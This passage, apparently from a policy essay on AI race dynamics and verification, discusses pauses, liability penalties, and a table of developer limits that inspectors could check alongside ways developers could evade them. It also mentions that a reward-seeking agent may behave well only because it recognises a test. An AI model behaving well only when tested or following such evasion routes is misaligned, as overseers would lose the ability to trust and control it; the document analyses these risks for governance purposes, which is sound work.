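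These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements of real countries, and they leave out one of the main obstacles, that inspections reveal secrets. Even so, they show a problem with long pauses. *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the US and China pause for five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main case. Limiting the growth of computing as well as its use would address the problem directly, because that growth shortens the warning. Gan also finds that racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible, so good monitoring doesn't ensure that countries will cooperate.

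Armstrong and colleagues' result on information suggests that an inspector who reveals that two countries are nearly level might make both more willing to cut corners if the agreement breaks down. But without inspections, neither country has much reason to believe that the other is complying, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust.

### Limits that outsiders can check

Agreements, insurance policies and laws all depend on whether outsiders can tell that a limit is in place. In the two-company game, a liability rule works only if the average payment exceeds 10. So the penalty has to be above 12.5 if an inspector catches 80% of companies that secretly drop a limit, and above 200 if the inspector catches only 5%.

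| Limit | What an outsider could inspect | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, permissions and network access | Accounts, keys, firewall settings and logs | Running a second, undeclared copy |
| Human approval | Records of decisions, and responses to planted bad requests | Approving everything unread |
| Frozen weights | A digital fingerprint of the weights file | Letting the agent learn through its notes |
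| Total training compute | Chips, data centres and electricity use | Training in secret or using better algorithms |
| Short training horizon | Training code and records | Treating a long job as one step |
| Optimisation pressure | Training code, records and saved versions of the model | Setting a penalty too weak to matter |

The first four leave physical or digital traces that an inspector can check without understanding the agent's reasoning. The last two describe a training process that may have ended months earlier. An inspector who receives only the finished weights can't tell how strongly training optimised them. Testing the agent's behaviour helps, but a reward-seeking agent may behave well because it recognises the test. Even accurate training records can mislead, since a developer may use a KL penalty only to keep training stable.

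Competition favours limits that outsiders can see. Customers, insurers and inspectors can see tool restrictions, so a careful company can get credit for them. A company that trains its agent less hard has trouble proving that it did so, and gets little or no credit in return for the lower scores. Yet Marklund and colleagues' argument is about optimisation pressure, and restricting tools doesn't remove a bad objective from an agent that later gets more access.

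Inspectors with access to training could narrow the gap. For example, Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers of some risk reports see material that the public version leaves out. An independent reviewer could confirm that a training run used a strict penalty or a short horizon without publishing the method. Such inspection is far easier within one country than between rival countries, because an inspector who can read the training code could also take it back to their own country.
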